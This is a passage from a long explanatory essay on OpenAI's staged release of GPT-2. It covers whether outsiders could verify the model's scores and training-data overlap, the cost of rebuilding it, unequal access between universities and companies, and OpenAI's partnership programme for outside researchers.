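Outsiders also could not test how well the full model learned from further training. Zhang complained in The Gradient that OpenAI had not fine-tuned GPT-2, so nobody could compare it directly with Google's BERT on tasks such as summarisation. Radford and colleagues said they planned to investigate fine-tuning, which other groups could have started in February if OpenAI had released the full model's weights.

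### Scores are hard to verify even with the weights

On LAMBADA, the full model by itself chose the right last word 52.66 per cent of the time. Radford and colleagues noticed that many of its wrong answers could have continued the sentence but could not have ended it. They therefore filtered out stop words, very common words such as "the", and accuracy rose to the reported 63.2 per cent. Without the filter, GPT-2 would not have held the record for accuracy. (The perplexity record was in no such danger.)

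The other tests needed preparation as well. Earlier researchers had standardised the texts, for instance by detaching punctuation from words and replacing rare words with a placeholder that hardly ever occurs on real web pages. Radford and colleagues wrote programs to undo as much of this as they could, which improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. Its lead on WikiText-103 was only 0.8 points, so an outsider who had the full model but skipped this step might well have concluded that it had not set a record there.

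A Hugging Face user, david5819, could not reproduce OpenAI's LAMBADA results for the public small model with a widely used set of testing programs. *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness* gives an accuracy of 32.6 per cent, where OpenAI had reported 46.0, and a perplexity of 40.1 instead of 35.1. The same user came within half a percentage point of a score that others had published for the model on a different test, so the software was evidently working. A missing stop-word filter could explain much of the gap in accuracy, since the filter raised the full model's score by more than ten points, but it does not obviously explain the gap in perplexity.

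The simplest way to find out would be to run OpenAI's own scoring code, which does not seem to be public. *gpt 2 issues 3*, an archive of messages left on GPT-2's code page, includes a request for it from July 2024, almost five years after OpenAI released the last of the weights. Critics in 2019 said little about this code, though anyone who wants to verify the scores needs it nearly as much as the weights. The discrepancies don't suggest that OpenAI invented anything, and a perplexity of 40 is still far better than 99.8.

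### Claims about the training data

A model can do well on a test because it saw the test, or something very like it, during training. Some pages in WebText were bound to share passages with the tests, so Radford and colleagues measured the overlap. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, they stored every eight-word sequence from WebText in a Bloom filter, a compact index that always matches a stored sequence and very rarely matches one that was not stored. They then counted how many of the eight-word sequences in each test also appeared in the index.

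For six common tests, the overlap with WebText ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 per cent and averaged 3.2 per cent. The same tests had a higher average overlap with their own official training texts, at 5.9 per cent. LAMBADA's overlap with WebText was 1.2 per cent, and when Radford and colleagues left out every example with any overlap, perplexity rose only from 8.6 to 8.7 and accuracy fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. The effect was larger on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. About 15 per cent of its news passages were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those. Radford and colleagues also found that WebText contained *The Jungle Book*, one of the books in the Children's Book Test, so they reported results from a different part of that test.

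No outsider has been able to check these figures, because doing so requires WebText, which has never been public. The release of the full weights in November did not change that. Outsiders also need WebText to assess the paper's most surprising result, the model's modest skill at translating French. OpenAI had tried to remove pages in other languages, and a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the dataset, about 500 times less than researchers normally used to train translation models. If the detector missed a good deal of French, the result would be less remarkable. Lowe found the evidence against mere memorisation "fairly convincing", because GPT-2's writing shared fewer word sequences with WebText than real web pages did, but Lowe had to rely on OpenAI for those numbers.

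People with the weights can partly get round the problem. WebText contains no links from after December 2017, so they can test the model on later writing, which it is very unlikely to have memorised. Researchers later got GPT-2 to reproduce passages from its training data, which can prove that a text was in WebText but not that it was absent. How much overlap matters depends on the claim. GPT-2's lead on LAMBADA was so large that the overlap would have to be many times what OpenAI reported to cast doubt on it. On WikiText-103 the lead was so narrow that a small benefit from overlap could have produced it. However, overlap gave the competing models the greater advantage, because the test shares 9.1 per cent of its word sequences with its own training text and only 2.4 per cent with WebText.

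### The replication at Brown

Outsiders who could not reproduce GPT-2 could still try to replicate it. Vanya Cohen and another master's student at Brown did so after OpenAI had released the large model but before it released the full one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another group, and trained it on OpenWebTextCorpus, their reconstruction of WebText. They could not tell whether their filtering matched OpenAI's, because OpenAI had not published the details. For example, they removed very short documents, then later saw from OpenAI's published sample that WebText included some. Their model still reached perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the tests.

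They also tried several times to ask OpenAI about the model and how it had scored the tests, without success. This makes the result more impressive than it looks. Pineau and colleagues cite a study by Edward Raff of 255 machine learning papers, in which 85 per cent of attempts to rebuild the work succeeded when the original authors helped and only 4 per cent when the authors did not respond. (Authors who expect their work to hold up may be readier to help, so the silence is probably not the whole cause.)

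In one way, a replication is better evidence than a reproduction. If two teams with different code and somewhat different data get similar scores, a hidden mistake in OpenAI's code is unlikely to explain both. But a replication supports the method, not the particular model. The students' replication left open whether OpenAI's figures for its own model and for overlap were exact. If it had failed, they would have learned very little, because they would not have known whether to blame their filtering, their settings or OpenAI's claims.

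### Reputation and Lowe's reply

Nobody seems to have suspected OpenAI of making up its scores. The objection is strongest when critics accept this, as Zhang did, and ask what happens when other laboratories expect the same trust. OpenAI had earned its reputation by publishing earlier work that people could run. If readers accept results they cannot check from a trusted laboratory, they must either do the same for every laboratory or decide which ones deserve it. A new group would find it hard to earn that trust the way OpenAI had.

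Reputation also offers little protection against honest mistakes. OpenAI miscounted its models' parameters, which was harmless, but without the weights outsiders would have found a faulty scoring program no easier to detect.

Lowe, who had worked on programs that hold conversations, took the doubts seriously but thought OpenAI had been open enough. It had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each hand-picked one took, something Lowe had not done and had rarely seen other researchers do. Lowe still wanted to know how many prompts OpenAI had tried before choosing the ones it showed. Lowe concluded that, with the sampling code included, the release "meets the standard of other published NLP papers" (NLP is natural language processing, the study of language by computer).

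### What conferences required

Lowe was right about the rules. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper itself, so no conference's policy applied to it, and the paper would hardly have broken the policies of the time anyway. In 2018 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), the leading machine learning conference, only allowed authors to attach code, and fewer than half of the accepted papers had any by the final deadline. In 2019 ICML, another large conference, strongly encouraged authors to supply code, and 67 per cent did.

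NeurIPS went further that year with a reproducibility programme, which Pineau and colleagues describe. Its organisers drew up a code policy the winter GPT-2 was announced, under which code was "expected but not enforced". The policy covered only papers that tested a new algorithm, and GPT-2 did not introduce one, as Lowe said and OpenAI's critics often pointed out. Authors covered by the policy could still withhold a dataset they were unable to release, for example for privacy reasons, as long as they explained why.

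NeurIPS also made authors fill in a checklist, which Pineau's team dated 27 March 2019, about six weeks after the announcement of GPT-2. The GPT-2 paper would have done well on some questions, such as those about the model's description and the source of the data, but the answer to others would have been "no". The paper has no link to the dataset, no error bars and no account of the computers used. It also omits the learning rates (the size of the adjustments in training), which the researchers said they had tuned by hand for each model. But authors could answer "no" and still have their papers accepted, and the checklist had no item for trained weights.

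OpenAI therefore broke no written rule by withholding the full model, and it disclosed about as much as many published authors did. But the standard Lowe had in mind was rising quickly. OpenAI withheld its training code in 2019. That year, 74.4 per cent of papers accepted at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, came with code, up from under half in 2018, even though authors faced no penalty for refusing to publish it.

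The comparison with other papers also leaves out how hard it is to replace the missing materials. When a small experiment is published without code, a graduate student can often rewrite the code and run it on one machine. Reproducing GPT-2 from its paper required tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The more a model costs to train, the less a written description helps, and the more useful its weights are to someone who wants to check it. Critics of the NeurIPS policy had argued against asking for code because few people could afford to rerun it. Pineau and colleagues answered that other groups had reproduced even BERT within months, although that is weak evidence that people with ordinary budgets could do the same.

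Publishing the materials does not guarantee that anyone will use them. When NeurIPS surveyed its reviewers, they reported 5,298 cases in which authors had supplied code. Reviewers looked at the code in 2,255 of these cases and found it useful in 1,315. Yet in 3,881 cases, reviewers without code said they wished they had it. If OpenAI had released everything in February, most readers would still have taken the scores on trust, but the few who checked them could have settled for everyone else whether they were right.

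### From withheld weights to API access

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next large language model, GPT-3 (2020). It offered API access instead, so outsiders could send text to the company's servers and receive the model's output. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, warned in The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* (2020) that OpenAI "could just turn off API access". Researchers who had downloaded GPT-2 faced no such risk, because nobody could take back their copies. Riedl also doubted that others would replicate such models, because the few groups with enough money were mostly companies with little reason to spend it on checking someone else's results.

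On Thursday 23 March 2023 OpenAI withdrew Codex, its model for writing computer programs, three days after announcing that it would. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, counted 96 computer science papers since August 2021 that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and thought this was probably an undercount. Their article in AI Snake Oil, *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023), explained that a newer model could not take its place, because a researcher who repeats an experiment on a different model and gets a different answer can't tell whether the cause is the model or a flaw in the original paper. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo, which The Decoder suggested was probably better at programming. Switching may have made sense for a software company, but it didn't help anyone who wanted to check a result about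 Codex.

After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using Codex. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the company would decide who counted as a researcher, had not said how long applicants would wait, and promised access only "for a limited period of time". Lowe had asked in 2019 whether limited access for researchers might have made GPT-2's results checkable, and OpenAI was then considering something similar. The Codex case suggests that such access lets researchers check results only if the owner commits to keeping it open and people the owner would not have chosen can get it.

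A model can also change while keeping its name. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) cite a test of whether a model can tell if a number is prime, on which performance varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI sold access to fixed versions, called snapshots, but in 2023 it kept them for only three months, according to AI Snake Oil. In a chat service, the company may also add hidden instructions, filters or a web search to the language model, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced a result.

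API users can also no longer calculate perplexity in most cases. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early model, whose owner gives researchers the probability of any word they choose. They describe a test sentence about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something else. A model that understands the situation should assign a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", even if it would have written neither. A researcher with GPT-2's weights can calculate both probabilities, but with a typical closed model they can only ask a question and read the answer, which tests something different.

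### How much research on closed models others can repeat

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published studies that had experimented with large language models. They began with 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. The team ran most of them 30 times and checked whether the original figures fell within the range expected to contain 95 per cent of the new results. They partly reproduced two of the five studies and could not reproduce the other three.

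Some differences were large. One study had reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 per cent of a set of Python programs into other programming languages, but the figure in the new runs was between about 46 and 55 per cent. The study did not specify the version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess. Another study had relied mostly on a Codex model, and Angermeir and colleagues could not repeat that part.

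Closed models were only partly to blame. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data and another 15 with too little to be usable. Among the 18 that looked promising, missing files affected six and unspecified software versions also affected six, with some overlap, while retired models affected five. Authors could have prevented most of these failures, whoever owned the model. Chance also played a part. One measure in one of the studies ranged from 50 to 82 per cent between runs with the same model and settings. Authors can still upload a missing file, but they can do nothing about a model's retirement afterwards.

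Owners also often retire their models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) covers 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. More than three-quarters were of commercial models available through an API, and 12 per cent were of open-weight models. In 41.6 per cent of mentions, the model's owner had retired it, or had set a date for doing so, within two years of the paper's publication. In 2.9 per cent, the model was retired before the paper appeared. A third of the papers citing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after the company had withdrawn it. These figures measure how often work can no longer be repeated, and do not show that the findings were wrong.

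Models can become unavailable soon after a study uses them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it originally named were no longer on offer, some of them only a month after the measurements. Part of the work could still be checked because 293 raw outputs had been saved along with the summary statistics. Saved outputs let other people redo the analysis, though not the experiment, and any researcher who uses a closed model can easily keep them.

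Michaelov and colleagues accept a closed model as proof that a machine can do a certain task, and as a source of answers that people can check independently, such as mathematical proofs. They also think that researchers who study how AI affects the public should test the products the public uses. They recommend open weights for measuring, comparing or explaining models, and want the training data as well for questions about its overlap with test data. A few developers now publish the weights, training data and training code, for example for the Pythia and OLMo models, which is more than OpenAI has released for GPT-2.

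Conferences have been slow to make rules about the use of closed models. The only policy Michaelov and colleagues know of is in the guidance from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences and tells reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models. Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist much like the NeurIPS one, but would let reviewers reject a paper that uses a closed model if its authors cannot justify their conclusions in spite of it.

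## Unequal access: who could rebuild GPT-2 and who had to wait

Before November 2019, researchers who wanted the full model could, in principle, train one like it, but the computing cost tens of thousands of dollars. A large company or a government could easily afford that, but most university groups could not. Some critics therefore cared less about the loss to science as a whole than about which researchers bore it.

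### Anandkumar's argument

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, took this objection furthest. Nvidia is a leading maker of GPUs, the chips that many groups use to train such models. She tweeted that OpenAI's decision was "Malicious BS" and wrote in a blog post that it was using its influence to "make ML research more closed and inaccessible". When Vincent interviewed her for The Verge, she gave her reasons more calmly and stressed that she was speaking personally.

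Anandkumar argued that retraining GPT-2 takes more computing power than most academics can get, but that a determined or well-funded group, such as a state that runs online propaganda campaigns, can get it fairly easily. Withholding the weights therefore keeps the model from most academics but hardly delays the people with the strongest motive to abuse it, so the public gets very little protection. She called automated spam and misinformation a real threat, but did not think that limiting access to one model would solve the problem.

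Anandkumar made the same case later that month in *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019), a live-streamed panel organised by the machine learning podcast TWIML. The other speakers were Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Robert Munro, and Stephen Merity, an independent researcher. According to VentureBeat, she was more specific this time about who would suffer, naming students, and academics in marginalised communities who had the least access to resources. Askell and Brundage said that OpenAI had considered giving vetted researchers and companies access to the model.

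Some of her other remarks fit the argument less well. On the panel she said it was "so easy" to look up the published ideas and reproduce GPT-2, although she thought most academics could not afford to. Presumably she meant that the ideas were easy to find, even if the computing power was not. She also told Axios, "We're still very far away from the risks". If so, it hardly mattered whether propagandists could rebuild GPT-2. Her argument about unequal costs is more useful than her claim about distant risks, because it should also trouble people who think the model was dangerous.

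Anandkumar's job at Nvidia may have given her a commercial interest, but it is hard to say which way this would have pushed her. Nvidia gains when more people train large models. Free weights let people skip the most expensive round of training, though they may still buy chips to fine-tune and run the model. In August 2019, six months after Anandkumar's request to OpenAI, Nvidia published the code for training a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters but not the model's weights, which was less than she had asked of OpenAI. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity, and another pointed out that a chip maker has more to gain from publishing code than weights.

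### If rebuilding was easy, what did academics lose?

Sam Bowman told Axios that OpenAI's decision felt like "a worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed researchers down without making anyone safer in the long term. In an essay reproduced by Zeus News, Zachary Lipton argued that GPT-2 was an ordinary advance that could be expected "in a month or two, from any of tens of equally strong NLP labs". A reader objected that OpenAI had admitted this and only wanted to buy a little time. Lipton replied that OpenAI had tried to address the question but hadn't answered it convincingly, and that withholding this particular model achieved nothing.

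The objections that withholding GPT-2 was futile and that it held back research appear to conflict. If tens of laboratories could rebuild the model in a month or two, researchers did not lose much. If rebuilding it was hard enough to set researchers back, it should also have set back spammers and propagandists, so the delay had some use.

The critics can answer that rebuilding GPT-2 was harder for some researchers than for others. Anandkumar based her argument on this difference. Lipton was describing strong laboratories, and the researchers who lost most worked elsewhere. Bowman's complaint is harder to defend, because it compares a short-term loss with a long-term benefit that OpenAI had never promised. In the long term, researchers had the weights too. A fair comparison would weigh what researchers lost in those nine months against what abusers could not do then.

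Lipton's forecast was nearly right about how fast a strong laboratory could work. According to Shevlane, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI began work in April 2019 on Grover, a family of similar models that write news articles, and finished in late May. The largest Grover was about the size of the full GPT-2. But the team did not publish that version until September, and nobody else put a comparable model online before August. Everyone outside the strong laboratories had to wait until somebody chose to publish, and Lipton's forecast did not cover when that would happen.

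### What a rebuild cost in 2019

Training a model takes code, data and computing power, and outsiders could get most of the code and data for GPT-2. The training text came from public web pages. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who tried to rebuild the model, told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". Leahy had never worked with this type of network and spent about 200 hours on the project. He thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same if they could get the computing power.

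Shevlane puts the price of that computing at $25,000 to $50,000, if bought from a cloud company, which rents out its machines by the hour. Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, calculated what OpenAI's own training run would have cost at 2019 prices. By his account, the company used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip per hour:

32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008

The table compares this with other estimates.

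| Source | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | $50,000 | One month on 80 rented GPUs |
| Howard | $100,000 | The same, with trial and error |
| Howard | $20,000 | Ten months on eight GPUs bought for the purpose |
| Leahy, in Shevlane | $43,000 | A rebuild that turned out much weaker than GPT-2 |
| Gokaslan and colleagues | $50,000 | One run of their rebuild at Brown |
| Gokaslan, in Shevlane | Under $10,000 | One slow run of more than a month |
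| Karpathy, in Willison | $43,000 | OpenAI's own run |

Most of these prices are for a single successful run, but people rebuilding a model from its description cannot count on the first run working. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth of donated computing to train ten models, the first of which was the best. Leahy used $43,000 worth, and his model fell well short of GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data, and would have done far better with another month and more money. A university group with only enough money for one run could not absorb a failure as a company could, so the price of a single run understates the barrier the group faced.

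The cheap route was also slow. A group that bought eight GPUs on 15 February 2019, the day Howard published his estimate, and started training at once would have finished in mid-December, nearly six weeks after OpenAI released the full model. It could have used the machine for little else in the meantime, so it would have done better to wait for the release.

Some groups did not have to pay. Howard noted that most organisations working on AI already had eight or more GPUs, that Amazon gave start-ups up to $100,000 in computing credits, and that Google lent dozens of TPUs to research organisations that qualified. This weakens Anandkumar's first premise, but only for people who could get such help. Leahy had effectively given up when Google's staff, who had asked him for feedback on their chips, offered him a much larger machine. The Brown students applied unsuccessfully through Google's website,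 then succeeded through someone at their university who knew the head of the programme.

Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google was generous because it wanted papers that would show off its chips, which for a time were much easier to train GPT-2 on than Nvidia's. The two cases are too few to show how Google treated applicants in general, but they fit what Anandkumar said on the panel about the academics with the fewest resources, who would often have lacked contacts as well as money.

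### Which abusers the price could stop

In OpenAI's report on the release, Solaiman and colleagues divide possible abusers into three tiers. The lowest is people with little skill or money who act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier is moderately skilled programmers who might build something like a spam tool. The top tier is skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored ones. The table lists these tiers alongside the researchers and gives a rough judgement of how withholding the weights affected each.

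| Group | Money for a rebuild | Skill | Motive | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company laboratory | Yes | High | Research, products, selling hardware | Slight: could train its own |
| University group with donated computing | Not needed | Sufficient | Research | Months of extra work |
| University group without it | Rarely | Often sufficient | Research | Had to wait or use smaller versions |
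| State-sponsored group | Yes | High | Political influence | A short delay at most |
| Builder of spam tools | Possibly | Moderate | Profit | Possibly deterred until others published |
| Curious or ideological amateur | No | Low | Mischief, politics | Blocked, but would also need an easy interface |

The price excluded both researchers and spammers who couldn't afford it, but Anandkumar leaves the spammers out of her argument. She would be right to if rich abusers were likely to cause most of the harm, as Howard also believed. OpenAI came close to agreeing. Solaiman and colleagues thought the top tier of potential abusers was the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2, and they knew that several governments had experimented with it and other language models.

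So the policy was most likely to prevent harm from the middle tier, people who could turn a downloaded model into a spam tool but would not spend $50,000 to build the model themselves. OpenAI monitored public forums for such misuse. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no evidence that anyone had begun writing the code. It concluded that the lower tiers were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

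This helps Anandkumar's case, since the potential abusers who could not afford to rebuild GPT-2 showed little sign of trying to misuse it. They could already download the smaller versions and had apparently done little with them. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI collected it before releasing the full model, and because a spammer who works in private leaves no trace on a forum.

Academics could use each smaller version of GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, and from late May they could email Zellers for the largest Grover. He searched for the sender's name online, and told Shevlane that an educational address might help. Shevlane calls the process very insecure, but it was free for applicants. Researchers who could work with a model trained on news had to wait about three and a half months for one roughly the size of the full GPT-2, while those who needed that model itself, for instance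 to study what it had learned from WebText, had to wait nearly nine.

### OpenAI's reply and the companies that held back

OpenAI's answer, which it had given in February, was that withholding the weights would at first leave fewer groups able to publish an equivalent. Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the disadvantage to other researchers and was looking for ways to "alleviate" it, such as inviting more people to test the model. OpenAI later shared the larger versions with four research institutions. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, said that sharing with trusted participants had "minimized" the advantage that closed publication gives to large institutions. That seems generous, given that Shevlane notes that nearly 500 organisations had papers at a single conference, ICML, in 2020, and that 54 per cent of the papers had only academic authors.

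Few groups published an equivalent of GPT-2 at first, as OpenAI had predicted, partly because groups that could have done so held back. In August OpenAI said that none of the groups it knew to have replicated GPT-2 had yet released a full-size version. Hugging Face had trained its own version and promised not to publish a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule even though it thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for a paper on detecting machine-written text, and did not publish the model either.

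Shevlane estimates that all this delayed a malicious downloader's access to a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months, and calls the staged release a partial success. The Brown students published their model's weights in August, and in September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that was easier to steer than GPT-2.

By not publishing their models, the companies lengthened the delay and made access more unequal. For several months, researchers at a handful of companies could work with models of about GPT-2's full size, while most university groups had only the medium one. If somebody had published an equivalent in April, as Lipton's forecast implied, academics would have had little to complain about. OpenAI could count each extra month as a success, but the delay also prolonged the disadvantage that Anandkumar described.

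By November OpenAI had accepted part of Lipton's view. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer valid, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, so motivated people could replicate the rest. OpenAI had done both on the first day, but this was not quite a reversal, since it had claimed only to be buying time. In the meantime, it had seen little misuse, and other people had published similar models. An OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of such models contributed to the final release.

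### The price of GPT-2 since then

Anandkumar feared more broadly that large companies would close the field to everyone else. For GPT-2, the cost of training is no longer an obstacle. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that beat the full GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests, in 3.04 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. This cost about $73, according to Willison. Karpathy calculates that the price has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year.

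The $73 covers a single run of a recipe that others had already refined, so, like the 2019 figures, it leaves out the cost of trial and error. The resulting model is comparable to GPT-2 but not a copy of it. Many of the improvements came from another project with public code, so openness helped bring the price down.

The price fell far too late to help anyone in 2019. If it had dropped steadily at Karpathy's rate, though the real decline was surely less smooth, a run that cost $43,000 in February 2019 would still have cost about $22,000 when OpenAI released the full model that November. It would have reached $10,000 in the autumn of 2020 and $1,000 in the spring of 2023. A group with $1,000 to spend would have waited about four years to train its own model, compared with nine months for OpenAI to release the original.

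### Larger models and the gap between universities and companies

Cheap training for an old model also doesn't help a group that wants to study a new and much larger one. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, cost far more to train than GPT-2. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* tracks how long other groups took to match it. The AI company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, the first equally good model that Rethink Priorities counts as open source, took 23 months.

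For GPT-2, the first public weights of a model similar in size to the largest Grover appeared about three months after that Grover was completed. The corresponding gap for GPT-3 was 16 months. Two master's students with donated computing put the first equivalent of GPT-2 online, but outsiders who wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3 had to wait for one of the world's largest companies to train it and decide to share it.

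This is close to what Anandkumar had feared, but the cost of computing explains much of it. Even if OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full on the first day, university groups still could not have trained a GPT-3. A company can make up for this difference in means by publishing its weights, as Google did with BERT. Mark Riedl acknowledged in The Gradient that large companies had until then made AI more widely available. When a company withholds the weights of an expensive model, groups that cannot afford to train their own have no substitute.

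As early as 2020, Riedl said that larger models kept doing better on popular tests and that "Universities can no longer compete on this", though academics could still find new methods that worked on smaller models. A $73 GPT-2 suits that work. It is much less useful for studying abilities that appear only in larger models, since even GPT-2's modest ability to answer factual questions was almost absent from its smallest version.

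## Outside scrutiny: who could test the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 on the grounds that it could be dangerous, and outsiders had as much reason to check that claim as to check the model's test scores. For GPT-2 to be dangerous in the way OpenAI feared, it had to write well enough to deceive, readers had to believe what it wrote, using it had to be cheaper than paying writers, and someone had to want to use it to deceive people. Researchers with the full model could have tested all but the last of these conditions, but without it they had to rely on OpenAI.

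### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's essay

The EFF set out this objection in an essay later in February 2019. It took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model. It complained that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of general risks, without a rigorous assessment, and had withheld what independent researchers needed to make one. The EFF doubted that any single organisation could objectively judge the ethical and policy effects of its own work. It wanted OpenAI to give academics full access and to consult more researchers and policy experts before making a similar decision.

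In its announcement, OpenAI thanked eleven people for comments on a draft. Several of them, including Sam Bowman, worked elsewhere, but commenting on a draft is a much weaker check than testing the model.

OpenAI's internal evidence was informal. A senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron remembered using GPT-2 in an airport around the turn of the year to invent news stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted samples for colleagues and told them how many attempts each had taken, so that nobody would mistake a lucky result for a typical one. They grew more worried as the writing improved. The samples were reasonable evidence that the model wrote well, but they could not show how many readers would believe an invented article or what a propagandist would do with one.

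In April, two months after the announcement, another member of OpenAI's policy team alarmed Cameron by pointing out that "we are nowhere near where we need to be" in researching such questions. EFF's criticism was fair at the time, and at least some people at OpenAI evidently came to a similar view.

EFF also objected that OpenAI had let a small number of journalists try the full model before the announcement, and blamed this for articles with titles like "Brace for the robot apocalypse". Some researchers were offended too. Shevlane quotes a tweet from one who asked people to reflect on how reporters "knew about this work longer than other scientists". Rowan Zellers of the Grover project wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that journalists got a demonstration of the most capable GPT-2, while researchers who wanted to defend against machine-written disinformation were at first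 offered only a demonstration of a weaker one.

This resentment was partly about status, but researchers also had a better reason for it. Typing prompts into a demonstration can show that a model is able to write an impressive passage, but it is a poor way to find out how often the model fails or whether a campaign could keep the output on message. Researchers would normally have checked these things. Early reports therefore gave the public a vivid idea of the danger that few independent experts could confirm or correct.

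### Model builders and experts on disinformation

Several of the researchers Shevlane interviewed thought their own field should judge whether GPT-2 was safe. Bellamy, a postdoctoral researcher at an American university, argued that people would understand a model's good and bad uses less well if only its makers could try it. Large models have too many abilities and quirks for one paper to cover, and many people trying different things will notice what a single team missed.

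Alexis, a doctoral student at Berkeley, tended to doubt any reported advance until he could test it himself. But he saw a problem with publishing a model to find out whether it is dangerous. By the time researchers establish that people can misuse it, he said, "it's too late", because everybody has it.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wanted OpenAI to publish the weights online as a test. It matters less for EFF's proposal to let academics examine the model before the general public could. But each additional academic with a copy makes a leak more likely, so a company that fears misuse has some reason to keep the group small.

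OpenAI's staff argued that model builders were often the wrong people to ask about GPT-2's dangers. Robin, a member of the policy team, told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a lot with technical questions such as detection. But if the question was how somebody might use GPT-2 to topple governments in East Africa, Robin said, nobody in the AI community "has a clue how to think about that", whereas experts on disinformation do. OpenAI was therefore talking to a range of experts.

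Robin was right that skill in building models gives little insight into how propagandists choose their targets or organise their work. Shevlane adds that AI researchers had a professional interest in treating the danger as a technical matter, since they wanted to write papers about a model that everyone was discussing. The historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut made a similar criticism of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Hurlbut argued that the scientists there reduced a broad question about the public good to one about laboratory hazards, which they were the obvious people to answer.

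However, Robin's reply is about which outsiders should have had the model, and it does little to justify keeping it from nearly all of them. Experts on disinformation need access too. A political scientist who wants to know whether readers believe GPT-2's articles must first get some of those articles. Shevlane points out that OpenAI could work with only a handful of the vast number of social scientists who might have had something to contribute.

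Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the release, later wrote much the same about AI companies in general. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), she accepts that developers probably understand a system best, but argues that understanding its effects takes a mix of expertise "rarely housed in one organization". She also thinks it is unrealistic to wait for long-term evidence about a powerful, high-risk system. On that view, a company should bring in outsiders early, but will still have to make its release decision before they finish their work.

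### How the partnership programme worked

OpenAI responded to the demand for access with a partnership programme, which it announced in May 2019 along with the medium model. It offered to share the two larger versions, including the full model, with partners in AI and security who were working to prepare society for such systems. Researchers applied through an online form. OpenAI sought research on detecting the model's output, on its biases and on its potential for misuse, and also invited organisations that the technology might affect.

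OpenAI's staff then had to approve the proposed research. Successful applicants signed an agreement that allowed only non-commercial use, tied them to the approved project and prohibited them from passing the model on. According to a passage from OpenAI's report that Shevlane quotes, some partners got the model itself and others got a "secure sampling interface", through which they could generate text without holding the weights. In August OpenAI published a version of the agreement for other organisations to use, and named four research partners:

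| Partner | Subject | Finding in OpenAI's announcement of November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell University | Whether people fall for disinformation written by language models | Readers found the full model's text slightly more credible than the large model's |
| Middlebury Institute of International Studies | How terrorists and extremists could use GPT-2 | Fine-tuned versions could write propaganda for four ideologies |
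| University of Oregon | Biases in GPT-2 | None |
| University of Texas at Austin | Whether software can still detect GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning | None |

The choice of partners fits Robin's argument, since two of the four subjects mainly concerned human behaviour. Everyone else had the same access as the general public, including the two Brown students who later rebuilt the model. They had originally wanted to study GPT-2 itself but did not get it from OpenAI.

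The collection of GPT-2's output that OpenAI published in May gave outside researchers some help. It covered all four versions, including the two that OpenAI was still withholding. Each version had about 250,000 samples produced with top-k sampling, a common method of choosing words, and as many without it. With these roughly 2 million samples, researchers could measure how repetitive the full model was, for example, or compare its writing with that of the smaller ones. They could not choose its prompts, so they could not see how it responded to a request for propaganda on a particular subject, and they could not fine-tune it.

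### The Washington team's offer and its own policy

Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington were among those who sought access. Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI offered them a demonstration of one of the middle-sized versions, without the weights or any way to change how the program picked each word.

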